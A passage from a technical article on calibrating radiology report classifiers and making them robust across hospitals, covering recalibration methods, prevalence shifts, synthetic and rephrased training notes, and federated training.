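The Brier score is 0.140 in this example, and lower is better. Replacing the three probabilities with the observed frequencies would reduce the ECE to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.127, because each group would still contain reports both with and without effusion.

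A low ECE therefore doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that gave all 100 reports a probability of 0.42, the overall share with effusion, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.244. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares such a program to a weather forecast that gives the same long-run average every day.

Acute bleeding was present in 40% of the test reports, so predicting a probability of 0.40 for every report would have given a Brier score of 0.240. Mansuri and colleagues found a score of 0.118 for the classification head trained on real reports and 0.252 for the one trained on synthetic reports. The Emory model trained on synthetic reports therefore gave slightly worse probabilities for acute bleeding than the constant prediction, although it ranked reports well overall.

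### Calibration with many labels

Pooling labels can hide calibration errors in each label. Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.70 probability of fracture to one set of 100 reports and a 0.70 probability of effusion to a second set of 100. If 50 reports in the first set have a fracture and 90 in the second have an effusion, the pooled frequency is 0.70 and the pooled ECE is 0, though the predicted probability for each label is off by 20 percentage points.

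Calculating ECE for each label separately avoids this but can understate miscalibration for rare findings. Suppose a classifier flags 8 of 1,000 reports with a probability of 0.90, and only 4 of the flags are right. If its other 992 probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only about 0.003, because the 0.40 gap between predicted probability and accuracy affects so few reports.

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* proposes grouping the positive and negative predictions separately and giving the two sets equal weight. In the example, the flagged reports would count for half of the measure, and the error would be 0.20. The team tested the method on MIMIC-III hospital notes, which have 8,930 possible diagnosis and procedure codes. When the team divided the range of probabilities into equal intervals, as is common, 40% of the occupied intervals contained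 ten predictions or fewer. The new method reduced this to 2%, so its estimates depend less on a few notes.

The study also found that common remedies for rare labels can distort probabilities. On news articles with 103 topics, giving all positive examples extra weight in training raised BERT's macro-F1 from 67.8 to 68.7, but the new calibration error rose from 7.8 to 9.0 percentage points. Repeating examples of rare topics had a similar effect. Weighting positive examples by each topic's frequency was worse, with an error of 14.8 points and a slightly lower macro-F1. These methods train the model as if positives were more common than they are in use, so it isn't surprising that its probabilities become less accurate.

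Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets confidently right, did better. It lowered the calibration error to 5.4 points and also raised macro-F1 to 68.7. Results on the hospital notes were similar. However, all these tests used the same kind of text as the training data, so they don't show whether focal loss keeps its advantage on reports in another style.

### Three ways to refit the probabilities

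Recalibration starts by running the classifier on labelled reports it didn't train on and recording each logit $z$ with the correct label. Recalibration methods differ in how they convert the logit into a new probability.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, $T$, before applying the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(z / T)$$

The program tries different values of the temperature $T$ and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy, the same penalty used in training. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident model, while one below 1 moves them away from 0.5. Because $T$ is the only number to estimate, a fairly small set of reports can be enough.

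Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$, usually for each label separately:

$$p = \sigma(a z + b)$$

The intercept can raise or lower all the logits for a label, which temperature scaling can't do. Each label needs its own positive and negative reports. A simpler version fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, which I will call an offset.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability shouldn't fall as the score rises. The program sorts the reports by score, starts with their labels as 0s and 1s, and averages neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower value. For six reports with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5. The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This method can fit a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more data than the other methods. In this example, it assigns a probability of 1 to the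 highest scores based on only two reports.

The next table applies each method to the 100 reports on pleural effusion.

| Method | Low group | Middle group | High group | ECE | Brier score | Wrong labels at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.140 | 24 |
| Temperature scaling, $T = 1.25$ | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.080 | 0.138 | 24 |
| Platt scaling, $a = 1$, $b = 0.78$ | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.127 | 18 |
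| Isotonic regression | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.127 | 18 |

These are best cases, because the same reports are used for fitting and testing. Temperature scaling does poorly because all the classifier's logits are about 0.8 too low, and dividing them by a single number cannot raise them all.

### Why temperature scaling can't change a label at 0.5

The sigmoid function gives a probability above 0.5 exactly when the logit is positive. Dividing a logit by a positive temperature keeps its sign, so every report stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change exact match, F1 or per-label accuracy at that threshold, even if each label has its own temperature. In the example, it raises the middle group's predicted probability from 0.40 to 0.42. No temperature could raise it above 0.5, although 18 of the group's 30 reports describe an effusion.

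An offset can change a report's predicted label, because $z + b$ is positive whenever $z > -b$. With Platt scaling and a positive slope $a$, the condition is $z > -b/a$. Adding 0.78 to the logits in the example has the same effect on the predicted labels as lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.31.

If a hospital needs only yes-or-no labels, Platt scaling does no more than a new threshold for each label could. The same is true of isotonic regression, since it never reverses the order of two reports. At Emory, new thresholds closed only about half of the exact-match gap between the heads trained on synthetic reports and those trained on real ones.

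Temperature scaling changes labels at thresholds other than 0.5. With a threshold of 0.80 and a temperature of 2, a report needs an original probability of at least 0.94 to count as positive. A developer who fits a temperature after choosing such a threshold has to choose the threshold again.

### When a finding becomes rarer

If the only change between two hospitals is how common a finding is, the probabilities can be corrected by arithmetic. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of reports with the finding at the source hospital and $\pi$ the share at the target hospital. The correction multiplies the odds of the finding by the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds:

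$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{\pi / (1 - \pi)}{\pi_0 / (1 - \pi_0)}$$

Suppose a finding falls from 50% of reports to 10%. The overall odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the correction divides every report's odds by 9. A probability of 0.80, or odds of 4, becomes odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. A report now needs an original probability of 0.90 to reach 0.50.

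In logits, this is an offset of −2.20. Unlike a fitted offset, it requires only an estimate of how common the finding is at the target hospital. Flores and colleagues point out that this figure is often uncertain and can drift as patients and screening policies change.

The correction also assumes that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, meaning that reports with the finding look the same at both hospitals, and so do reports without it. That assumption is reasonable if both hospitals use the same template and one has sicker patients, but a change in writing style violates it.

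Suppose a classifier relies on the word "pneumothorax" without "No" directly before it. In the source hospital's templated reports, this pattern appears in 95% of positive reports and 1% of negative ones. Radiologists at the target hospital write freely. Some positive reports there use another term, and some negative ones say "the pneumothorax has resolved", so the pattern appears in 80% of positive reports and 10% of negative ones.

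If pneumothorax falls from 50% to 10% of reports at the same time, the correction lowers the probability for a report with the pattern from 0.99 to 0.91. The true probability is 0.47. The hospital has used the right formula and prevalence, but the pattern is now much weaker evidence of pneumothorax.

### Weighing errors by their cost

Calibrated probabilities make it possible to choose a threshold from the costs of errors. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed finding $C_{FN}$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

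$$\tau = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

When missing a finding is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the hospital should flag every report with a probability of at least 0.10. For this decision, the probabilities have to be accurate around 0.10, and it matters little whether a report scored 0.90 should have been scored 0.95.

Which classifier is better can depend on both the prevalence of positive reports and how much worse a missed finding is than a false alarm. In the invented example below, classifier A correctly labels 95% of positive reports and 80% of negative ones, while classifier B correctly labels 80% of positive reports and 95% of negative ones. The table gives errors per 1,000 reports, with each missed finding counted as nine false alarms.

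| Share of reports with the finding | A: missed, false alarms | A: total cost | B: missed, false alarms | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25, 100 | 325 | 100, 25 | 925 |
| 10% | 5, 180 | 225 | 20, 45 | 225 |
| 2% | 1, 196 | 205 | 4, 49 | 85 |

A developer who tested both on a balanced set would choose A, but a hospital where 2% of reports have the finding would do better with B.

Flores and colleagues propose a score for hospitals that know how to weigh missed findings against false alarms but don't know exactly how common a finding is. Medical experts set a lower and an upper limit for the prevalence, and the score averages performance over that range, taking the weighting of errors into account. It spaces the prevalences evenly in log odds, so the midpoint between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000.

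They show that the AUROC of a calibrated model is also a kind of average over prevalences. But the mix of prevalences depends on the model's own scores, so two models' AUROCs may average over different mixes. When they tested predictions of death in intensive care, the AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The sample was too small to draw conclusions about those groups in general.

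The cost calculation relies on the same assumption as the prevalence correction. If free writing makes classifier A miss more findings, the 95% and 80% figures no longer apply, and the hospital has to measure them again on its own reports.

### Drug labels and chest X-ray reports

The direction of miscalibration can differ between structured and free-written documents. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract terms such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 official American drug labels, which have standard sections and regulatory wording. They also used GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports. They calculated each extracted phrase's confidence from its token probabilities.

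On the drug labels, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident. About 98% of its extractions were correct, and its ECE was 0.055 or less in six of the seven sections analysed. In the seventh, on use in children, it was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.214. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, with an ECE of 0.147 for GPT-4.1 and 0.085 for Llama.

Both models did worst on findings the radiologist described as uncertain. Only 31% of GPT-4.1's extractions in this category were correct, and its ECE of 0.525 implies an average confidence of over 80%. This fits the difficulty classifiers have with phrases such as "cannot be excluded".

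Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the structure of the documents, but they also scored the two sets differently. For drug labels, another language model judged whether the text supported each extraction. For X-ray reports, an extraction had to match a physician's annotation exactly in wording and category. The same strictness about wording made the model that Park and colleagues tested look worse than it was. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from stricter scoring.

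The reversal is also uneven. The ECE was below 0.02 in the two largest drug-label sections, which supplied 89% of the extractions, so the models went from slightly underconfident to very overconfident. Because the study concerns phrases rather than yes-or-no labels, it doesn't show which way a template-trained classifier would err, but it gives a reason to doubt that a correction fitted on structured text will suit free-written text.

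### The same facts in four writing styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed the writing style while keeping the medical content fixed. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an informal message.

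They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state, to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes didn't label reports, so the results apply only indirectly to report classifiers.

When probes trained on the textbook style were tested on the other three styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095, from 0.775. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four language models. The best threshold changed much more, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles for one language model. Thresholds chosen on 200 test items are noisy, but a range that wide suggests that a change in style alone can make an old threshold useless.

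The probabilities were poorly calibrated in every style, including the textbook one. The table averages the ECE over all 16 combinations of language model and style.

| Recalibration | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.341 |
| Platt scaling | 0.135 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression overfitted the about 100 items available for fitting. They describe Platt scaling as having one parameter, but the standard form has two, a slope and an intercept, so it isn't clear which version they used.

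The conclusion that the probes remained miscalibrated after Platt scaling is less certain than it looks. The test used only about 100 items, in ten groups. If the items were spread evenly over those groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.10 by chance. The score of 0.135 is close to that, and a test this small can't show whether a model meets the usual standard of 0.05.

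### Temperatures fitted at another hospital

A vendor might calibrate a classifier on the source hospital's reports and ship it with the temperature set. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested this approach on models that read chest X-ray images, not reports. They trained two neural networks on images from Stanford and fitted a temperature for each finding on 202 more images from the same collection. They then applied these temperatures to images from MIMIC-CXR, another hospital's collection.

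All four temperatures were below 1 because the networks had been underconfident on the Stanford images. In the table, "confidence on errors" is the average probability a network assigned to its answer when that answer was wrong.

| Network and finding | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence on errors before | Confidence on errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
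| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence on errors rose in all four cases. This was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 moves every probability away from 0.5 without changing any labels, so the network makes the same errors with more confidence. The same would have happened at Stanford, where the temperatures were right.

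The better evidence against the imported temperatures is that they brought no clear benefit. ECE barely changed, and the Brier score didn't improve in any of the four cases. For pleural effusion, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.100 at Stanford and 0.181 on the new images, and scaling did not reduce the difference.

The temperatures for pneumothorax were also fitted on very little data. The study reports a frequency of 3.5% at Stanford, which would be about seven of the 202 images. Still, the basic problem applies equally to text. A temperature fitted on templated reports corrects the classifier's confidence on those reports, but free-written ones may need a correction in the opposite direction.

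### How many local reports recalibration needs

Fitting on the target hospital's own reports avoids that problem. The Emory result is a loose example, since the thresholds that helped the model trained on synthetic reports came from just 100 real ones. No study seems to have measured how many free-written reports it takes to recalibrate a classifier trained on templated reports.

The nearest evidence comes from *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026), which used language models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, such as methods and results. Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures on 200 labelled sentences and tested them on 200 others from the same collection. ECE fell in all 12 configurations, and for one model it fell from 0.24–0.31 to 0.07–0.10. The estimates are noisy, though. Before scaling, one configuration had an ECE of 0.151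 on the 200 test sentences but 0.117 on a sample of 2,000.

The probabilities a hospital gets from a prompted language model depend on whether the program adds or averages the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer. In the same study, switching from adding to averaging lowered one model's ECE from 0.270 to 0.041 but raised another's from 0.117 to 0.259, while accuracy hardly changed. Any temperature or offset is therefore valid only for the scoring method used to fit it.

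Two hundred reports may be enough to fit one temperature, but a temperature doesn't change which labels are assigned at a threshold of 0.5. Adding an offset to the logits can correct those labels, but each label needs its own offset. The precision of an offset depends mainly on the number of positive reports for that label, or of negative reports if those are scarcer. If that number is $m$, the margin of error is at least about $2/\sqrt{m}$ logits. With 16 positive reports, the margin is at least about half a logit, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to 0.38 or 0.62. The table shows how many randomly chosen reports a hospital would have to label to find 16 positives.

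| Share of reports with the finding | Reports to label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 |
| 10% | 160 |
| 2% | 800 |
| 0.4% (aortic dissection in the medBERT.de test) | 4,000 |

These are minimums, because reports the classifier scores near 0 or 1 add little information. In the pleural effusion example, 100 reports with 42 positives give a margin of 0.56 logits. The corrected probability for the middle group could then be from 0.45 to 0.72, so it might still fall on the wrong side of 0.5. With 400 reports, the range would narrow to 0.52 to 0.66.

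A hospital can save some labelling work by choosing more reports with mid-range scores. The offset stays valid because selecting reports by score doesn't change how often the finding is present at a given score. If the hospital instead selected reports by diagnosis, that rate would change, and a set with extra known positives would make the corrected probabilities too high unless the hospital also applied the prevalence correction.

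Where templated and free-written reports coexist, as at Mainz, each kind needs its own offsets. If the classifier underestimates only the free-written reports, as in the example, offsets fitted on both kinds together would be too small for those reports and too large for the templated ones. Fitting two sets doubles the labelling, but the reporting software should be able to show which reports used a template.

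## Training on more varied reports

To make a classifier recognise "air-space shadowing" as consolidation, a developer has to retrain it on reports that use that phrase or similar ones.

### Why more reports in one style don't help

Suppose a trauma centre's reports have capitalised headings, and 75% of the reports describe a pneumothorax. Radiologists at an outpatient clinic dictate without headings, and 25% of their reports describe one. The table shows what a classifier could learn about headings from three invented training sets.

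| Training reports | Positive, among reports with headings | Positive, among reports without headings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from each site | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| 200 from each site, in the same styles | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| 200 from each site, half in each style | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Doubling the number of reports only makes the classifier's estimate of the misleading link between headings and labels more precise. When each site supplies both styles, half of the reports with headings are positive, and so are half of those without, so relying on the headings no longer reduces the training loss.

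The training reports have to describe the same finding in different wording. Adding reports from a third hospital that uses capitalised headings and sees many cases of pneumothorax would add another source, but it would also strengthen the classifier's shortcut of predicting pneumothorax from those headings.

Training on varied reports also teaches a classifier what to do when a report doesn't mention a finding. In the earlier example, two models agreed on every templated report but disagreed on a report that didn't mention pneumothorax. If the training set includes one such report with a negative label, the penalty is 0.05 for the model that classified it correctly and 1.31 for the model that wrongly predicted pneumothorax, so training favours the first model.

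Training on a broad mix of reports doesn't always beat training on one closely matched collection. In Wu and colleagues' negation tests, training on all three other collections beat training on the best single one on only two of the four test sets. But it beat training on the worst single one on all four, so a mix is safer for a hospital that doesn't know which collection most resembles its own reports.

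### Three specialities at one hospital

In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) varied the training text but kept the amount roughly constant. They collected 2,955 sentences from the intensive care notes in MIMIC-III, each naming a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine). Two annotators with medical training marked whether the patient had the disease, didn't have it or might have it.

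The team trained a version of BERT on each speciality alone, on each pair and on all three. Every training set had 631 to 783 sentences, so the mixed sets had fewer from each speciality. Models trained on one speciality had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on that speciality, 0.87 on test sets that combined it with others, and 0.83 on test sets without it. On every test set, the average score rose with the number of specialities in the training set.

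That rise doesn't prove that variety helps with an unfamiliar speciality, because the more specialities a model was trained on, the more likely they were to include the one in the test. Only one of the three single-speciality models was trained on oncology, compared with two of the three trained on pairs and the one trained on all three. If every model scored 0.92 on specialities in its training data and 0.83 on others, the averages would rise from 0.86 to 0.89 to 0.92 with no other benefit from variety. A stricter test would use oncology sentences to compare a model trained on cardiology and pulmonology with models trained on only one of them.

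Speciality was also assigned by disease, not by who wrote the text, so the study is better evidence about a change of subject than about a change in writing style. Still, it suggests that a hospital with a fixed labelling budget should spread it across departments, since models trained on a mix of specialities did better overall with about the same number of sentences.

Khambete and colleagues also measured how much each training set differed from each test set, using the distance between sentence vectors. Larger distances were associated with lower AUROC for the "yes" and "no" labels, but not for "maybe". Checking how similar two hospitals' reports are could therefore miss problems with hedged statements.

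### More reports from Osaka

In *Finding-Centric Structuring of Japanese Radiology Reports and Analysis of Performance Gaps*, Tagawa, Momoki and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,344 CT reports, all from Osaka University Hospital, and tested them on reports from that hospital and six others in Japan. The models extracted each finding with its location, size and other details, and a finding counted as correct only if every detail was right. The best model's F1 was 85.8 out of 100 on Osaka reports and averaged 79.5 at the other six hospitals, ranging from 76.3 to 83.8.

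That model had been pre-trained on about 758,000 unlabelled radiology reports, also from Osaka. A model pre-trained on general Japanese text did almost as well in Osaka, with an F1 of 85.5, but averaged only 77.0 elsewhere. At one hospital, it scored 69.2, compared with 77.2 for the model pre-trained on reports. Pre-training on many reports from one hospital can help at others, perhaps because hundreds of thousands of reports contain far more ways of describing a finding than 1,344 do.

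To find out what made some reports harder, the team correlated features of the other hospitals' reports with the model's F1 on each report.

| Feature of the report | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|
| Share of phrases that never occurred in the training reports | −0.41 |
| Length of the sentences that describe abnormal findings | −0.40 |
| Share of findings that are abnormal and share a sentence with other findings | −0.40 |
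| Average length of the phrases | −0.26 |
| Length of the whole report | −0.17 |
| Number of findings | 0.04 |

Unfamiliar phrases and crowded sentences about abnormalities mattered much more than report length. But no single feature explains much of the variation in F1, since a correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17% of it.

Tagawa and colleagues say that contracts and costs make it difficult to add reports from the other hospitals, so they added more Osaka reports, equal to 40% of the original training set, and retrained the part of the model that finds phrases. Adding randomly chosen reports raised the average score at the other hospitals from 79.5 to 80.1. The best selection rule, which favoured reports with long phrases, raised it to 80.3. Choosing reports with many unfamiliar phrases did no better than random selection on average, although it helped more at one of the two hospitals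 with the lowest scores.

At best, the extra reports narrowed a gap of more than six points by less than one. This is good evidence that more labelled reports from the same hospital do little to improve a classifier's performance at other hospitals. But the study didn't test adding reports from other hospitals, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

The selection rules could still help a hospital that can get outside reports but can label only some of them. They use the model's output to choose reports, so they work on reports that have not been labelled yet.

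### Rewriting notes in another author's style

A hospital that can't get reports in other styles can try to create them. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for cases where knowing who wrote a note helps predict the diagnosis. For example, if one doctor sees most of the heart failure patients, a classifier can learn to treat that doctor's writing habits as a sign of heart failure.

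The ideal training set would contain each patient's note as every doctor or nurse in the data would have written it. With $N$ notes and $K$ authors, the classifier $h$ would then minimise the average penalty

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is an estimate of note $i$ as author $c$ would have written it, $y_i$ is the unchanged label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Every author's notes would have the same mix of diagnoses, so style could no longer predict the label.

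One version of the method uses a language model to write the missing notes:

1. Take a note, its label and other data on the patient, such as medication, laboratory results and vital signs.
2. Choose another author and find notes that this author wrote about patients with the same label and similar data.
3. Give the language model the original note and the matched notes, and ask it to rewrite the original in their style.
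4. Add the new note to the training set with the original label.

The matching in step 2 keeps a language model from copying facts about an author's patients along with the author's style. Suppose an author mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. Without matching, a model imitating this author's notes might make up a high reading for someone else's patient.

The paper's main clinical results come from another version, which changes the vectors that represent notes instead of producing readable text. It starts with patient $i$'s earlier progress note and finds a similar patient $j$ whose first note had the same author and whose discharge summary was by author $c$. It then estimates the vector of the discharge summary that $c$ would have written for patient $i$:

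$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_i^{\text{earlier}} + \big(x_j - x_j^{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and patient $j$'s vector changed from (1, 1) in the earlier note to (1, 4) in the discharge summary. If patient $i$'s earlier note had the vector (2, 1), the estimate would be (2, 4).

Both versions assume that the recorded data capture everything that influences both who writes the note and what it contains. If doctors pass difficult cases to a particular colleague for unrecorded reasons, the method will treat signs of difficulty as part of that colleague's style. The vector version also assumes that a change of author shifts the notes of similar patients by the same amount.

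The mathematical guarantee is also limited to cases where the authors and their styles stay the same and only the assignment of patients to authors changes. A new hospital has new authors, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method works there.

Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III to find medical conditions in notes and tested them on a separate collection, i2b2-2010. Adding the estimated vectors raised precision on i2b2-2010 by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. It did not improve results on MIMIC-III, as one would expect, since the method removes a clue that is useful there. Adding notes generated by a language model also helped on i2b2-2010, but less than any of the methods designed to break the link between author and label.

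Reweighting gives extra weight to notes with unusual combinations of author and diagnosis. It needs no new text, but if an author has only two notes about a diagnosis, the classifier has to learn from those two, however much weight they get. In simulations, reweighting was the better choice only when the estimated notes were badly wrong.

The paper also tested the language-model version on restaurant reviews. The team selected training reviews so that mentioning food was linked to the rating, then tested the classifiers on reviews where this link had changed. Rewriting reviews to break the link raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75, while adding unguided reviews, which did not break it, lowered accuracy to 0.62.

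The method uses the writing styles of other authors in the training data. A hospital whose reports all follow one template has no free-written reports to draw on, so it would need at least some from elsewhere.

### Synthetic text as a supplement

Three studies added synthetic text to real training text and tested the resulting models on real text. *Paying Per-label Attention for Multi-label Extraction from Radiology Reports* (Schrempf, Watson and colleagues, 2020) used stock sentences to help label head CT reports from Glasgow for 31 findings and diagnoses. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* (Cox, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write notes about cleft lip and palate operations. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) used three small language models to rephrase 4.6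 million notes from the MIMIC databases, and used some of the rephrased notes to train a model that assigns standard medical codes.

| Synthetic text added | Measure | Real text only | Real and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentences | F1, all mentions pooled | 0.906 | 0.928 |
| Stock sentences | macro-F1 | 0.534 | 0.766 |
| Operative notes, with all real notes | AUROC, cleft lip repair | 0.981 | 0.977 |
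| Operative notes, with 5% of real positives | AUROC, cleft lip repair | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| Rephrased notes | micro-F1, all codes | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Rephrased notes | micro-F1, 391 rare codes | 0.036 | 0.104 |

The gains were largest for rare labels. In the Glasgow study, some findings, such as abscess, occurred only once in the 230 reports. Schrempf and colleagues wrote five sentences for each label, such as "There is [label]" and "There may be [label]", for a total of 180 including variants. These sentences gave the model the names of rare findings and clear examples of doubt and negation.

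Synonyms remained a problem because the stock sentences contained only the label names. For instance, the model missed "arteriovenous malformation", which counted as a congenital abnormality. The team also tuned its models on the same 515 sentences it used for the final scores, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

The operative notes made little difference. With all the real notes in training, the classifiers were already nearly perfect. With only 5% of the positive notes, roughly two to four per procedure, AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.014 for the three procedures. It varied by more than that between random splits, so the gains may be due to chance.

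A surgeon who read 30 of the synthetic notes observed that they matched the dictation style of the surgeon whose notes had served as examples. Other surgeons might describe the same operation much more briefly. A language model given examples from only one author can therefore produce hundreds of notes without adding much variety. A developer who wants different styles has to supply examples from different authors or describe the styles in the prompt.

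Training on the rephrased notes nearly tripled F1 on rare codes, but the score remained very low. Each of these codes occurred only ten times in the data. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second copy of each rare case rather than from the new wording. This comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Why synthetic text fails as a replacement

Schrempf and colleagues also trained models on the stock sentences alone. Their best model's F1, pooled over all mentions, was 0.569, compared with 0.906 when trained on 838 real sentences. Its macro-F1 was 0.326, compared with 0.534. Of these studies, this comes closest to training a classifier on templates and testing it on free writing. The drop in F1 is large, but the real training set also had more than four times as many sentences, and a hospital's templated reports are richer than five stock sentences per label.

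The Emory models trained only on GPT-4o's reports showed that more fluent text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rephrasing has the advantage of starting with a real case, but it can lose details.

Liu and colleagues compared models trained and tested only on rephrased notes with models trained and tested only on the originals. The two sets performed about equally well at predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the billing group of a stay. For assigning about 8,000 medical codes, micro-F1 was 4% to 10% lower with the rephrased notes. A rephrased note can omit a minor diagnosis and still show that the patient is very ill. This comparison measures how much information the rephrased notes kept, not how well a model trained on them would read real notes.

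An automated fact check on a small sample found the same pattern. In notes rephrased by Llama 3.1, about 90% of the statements agreed with the original, but the notes kept only 59% of the original's facts. When the original was longer than 2,000 words, they kept only 31%. Notes rephrased by Mistral kept 81% overall.

Splitting long notes into passages of about 150 words before rephrasing them raised Llama's share from 31% to 79%. It also made the model invent slightly more information, because the context it needed was sometimes in another passage. Typical errors included confusing old events with current ones and mistaking blood pressure values for breathing rates.

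Lost details are a particular danger in training data, because each new text keeps the label of the original. If a language model rephrases a report labelled "pleural effusion: yes" and leaves out the effusion, the classifier is trained to predict an effusion that the text doesn't mention. Radiology reports are usually short, so rephrasing may lose less detail than it does with long notes, but a developer should still check that each label fits the new text.

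With that check, rephrasing could suit hospitals that have labelled templated reports but need training text that resembles free writing. The menu choices would supply the labels, and the language model would reword the reports, ideally guided by reports from several clinicians. None of these studies tested this approach. It changes only the training data, unlike rewriting a free-written report before classification.

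Rephrased notes still need privacy protection. Liu and colleagues point out that each one is based on a real patient's record, so a hospital can't treat it as anonymous.

### Training across hospitals

The most direct way to make training reports more varied is to collect them from several hospitals. Khambete and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a cancer classifier trained on data from several hospitals also worked at others, with a slight loss of performance at the training hospitals. That tradeoff is reasonable for a model meant for wide use, but a hospital that will only use the model on its own reports may prefer to train locally.

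Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without exchanging reports. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own reports and sends the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result for another round. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and its copy has the weights $\phi_k$, the usual average is

$$\phi = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\,\phi_k$$

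Hospitals with more examples get more influence, so the house style of the largest one can still dominate.

*FedPref* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a language model to extract nine diseases and their locations from chest X-ray reports. It divided 4,800 reports among six simulated hospitals that differed in size and mix of diseases. The table shows F1 out of 100 on separate reports from the same sites.

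| Training | Average over the six sites | Worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Each site on its own | 66.6 | 59.0 |
| Federated | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| All reports pooled | 71.8 | 70.0 |

Federated training helped the smallest sites most, raising their scores by 4.5 and 9.5 points. Two of the three largest sites did slightly worse with it than when they trained alone. On 400 other reports with manually checked labels, training on pooled data again beat federated training by about three points.

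All the reports came from one public database, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so the simulated hospitals didn't have different writing styles or labelling rules. The study shows that small hospitals benefit from sharing what they learn from limited data, but it can't show whether federated training makes a classifier more robust to unfamiliar wording.

*OmniMed-FL* (2026) combined chest X-rays with notes constructed for the experiment. Federated training kept 94% of the pooled model's performance when the mix of diagnoses differed moderately between sites. Larger differences reduced performance more than federated training itself did. Hospitals that specialise in different diseases may therefore gain less, even though their reports would add the most variety.

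Keeping the reports in each hospital doesn't fully protect them. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in a worst case with no defences, a malicious central server could reconstruct substantial parts of the text from the updates it received.

### When hospitals label differently

Hospitals also have to agree on what the labels mean. Suppose hospital A marks a finding as present when a report says it "cannot be excluded", while hospital B marks it as absent. If A supplies 60% of the training reports with this phrase, a classifier that uses only the phrase will give the finding a probability of 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, it will mark the finding as present in every report with the phrase, which is wrong by B's rule.

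A classifier that also uses house style can get every training label right by applying hospital A's rule for hedged statements to reports that look like A's, and the other hospital's rule to the rest. The mixed training set then rewards the shortcut it was supposed to remove. At a third hospital, the classifier would interpret hedged statements by the rule of whichever training hospital had the more similar style.

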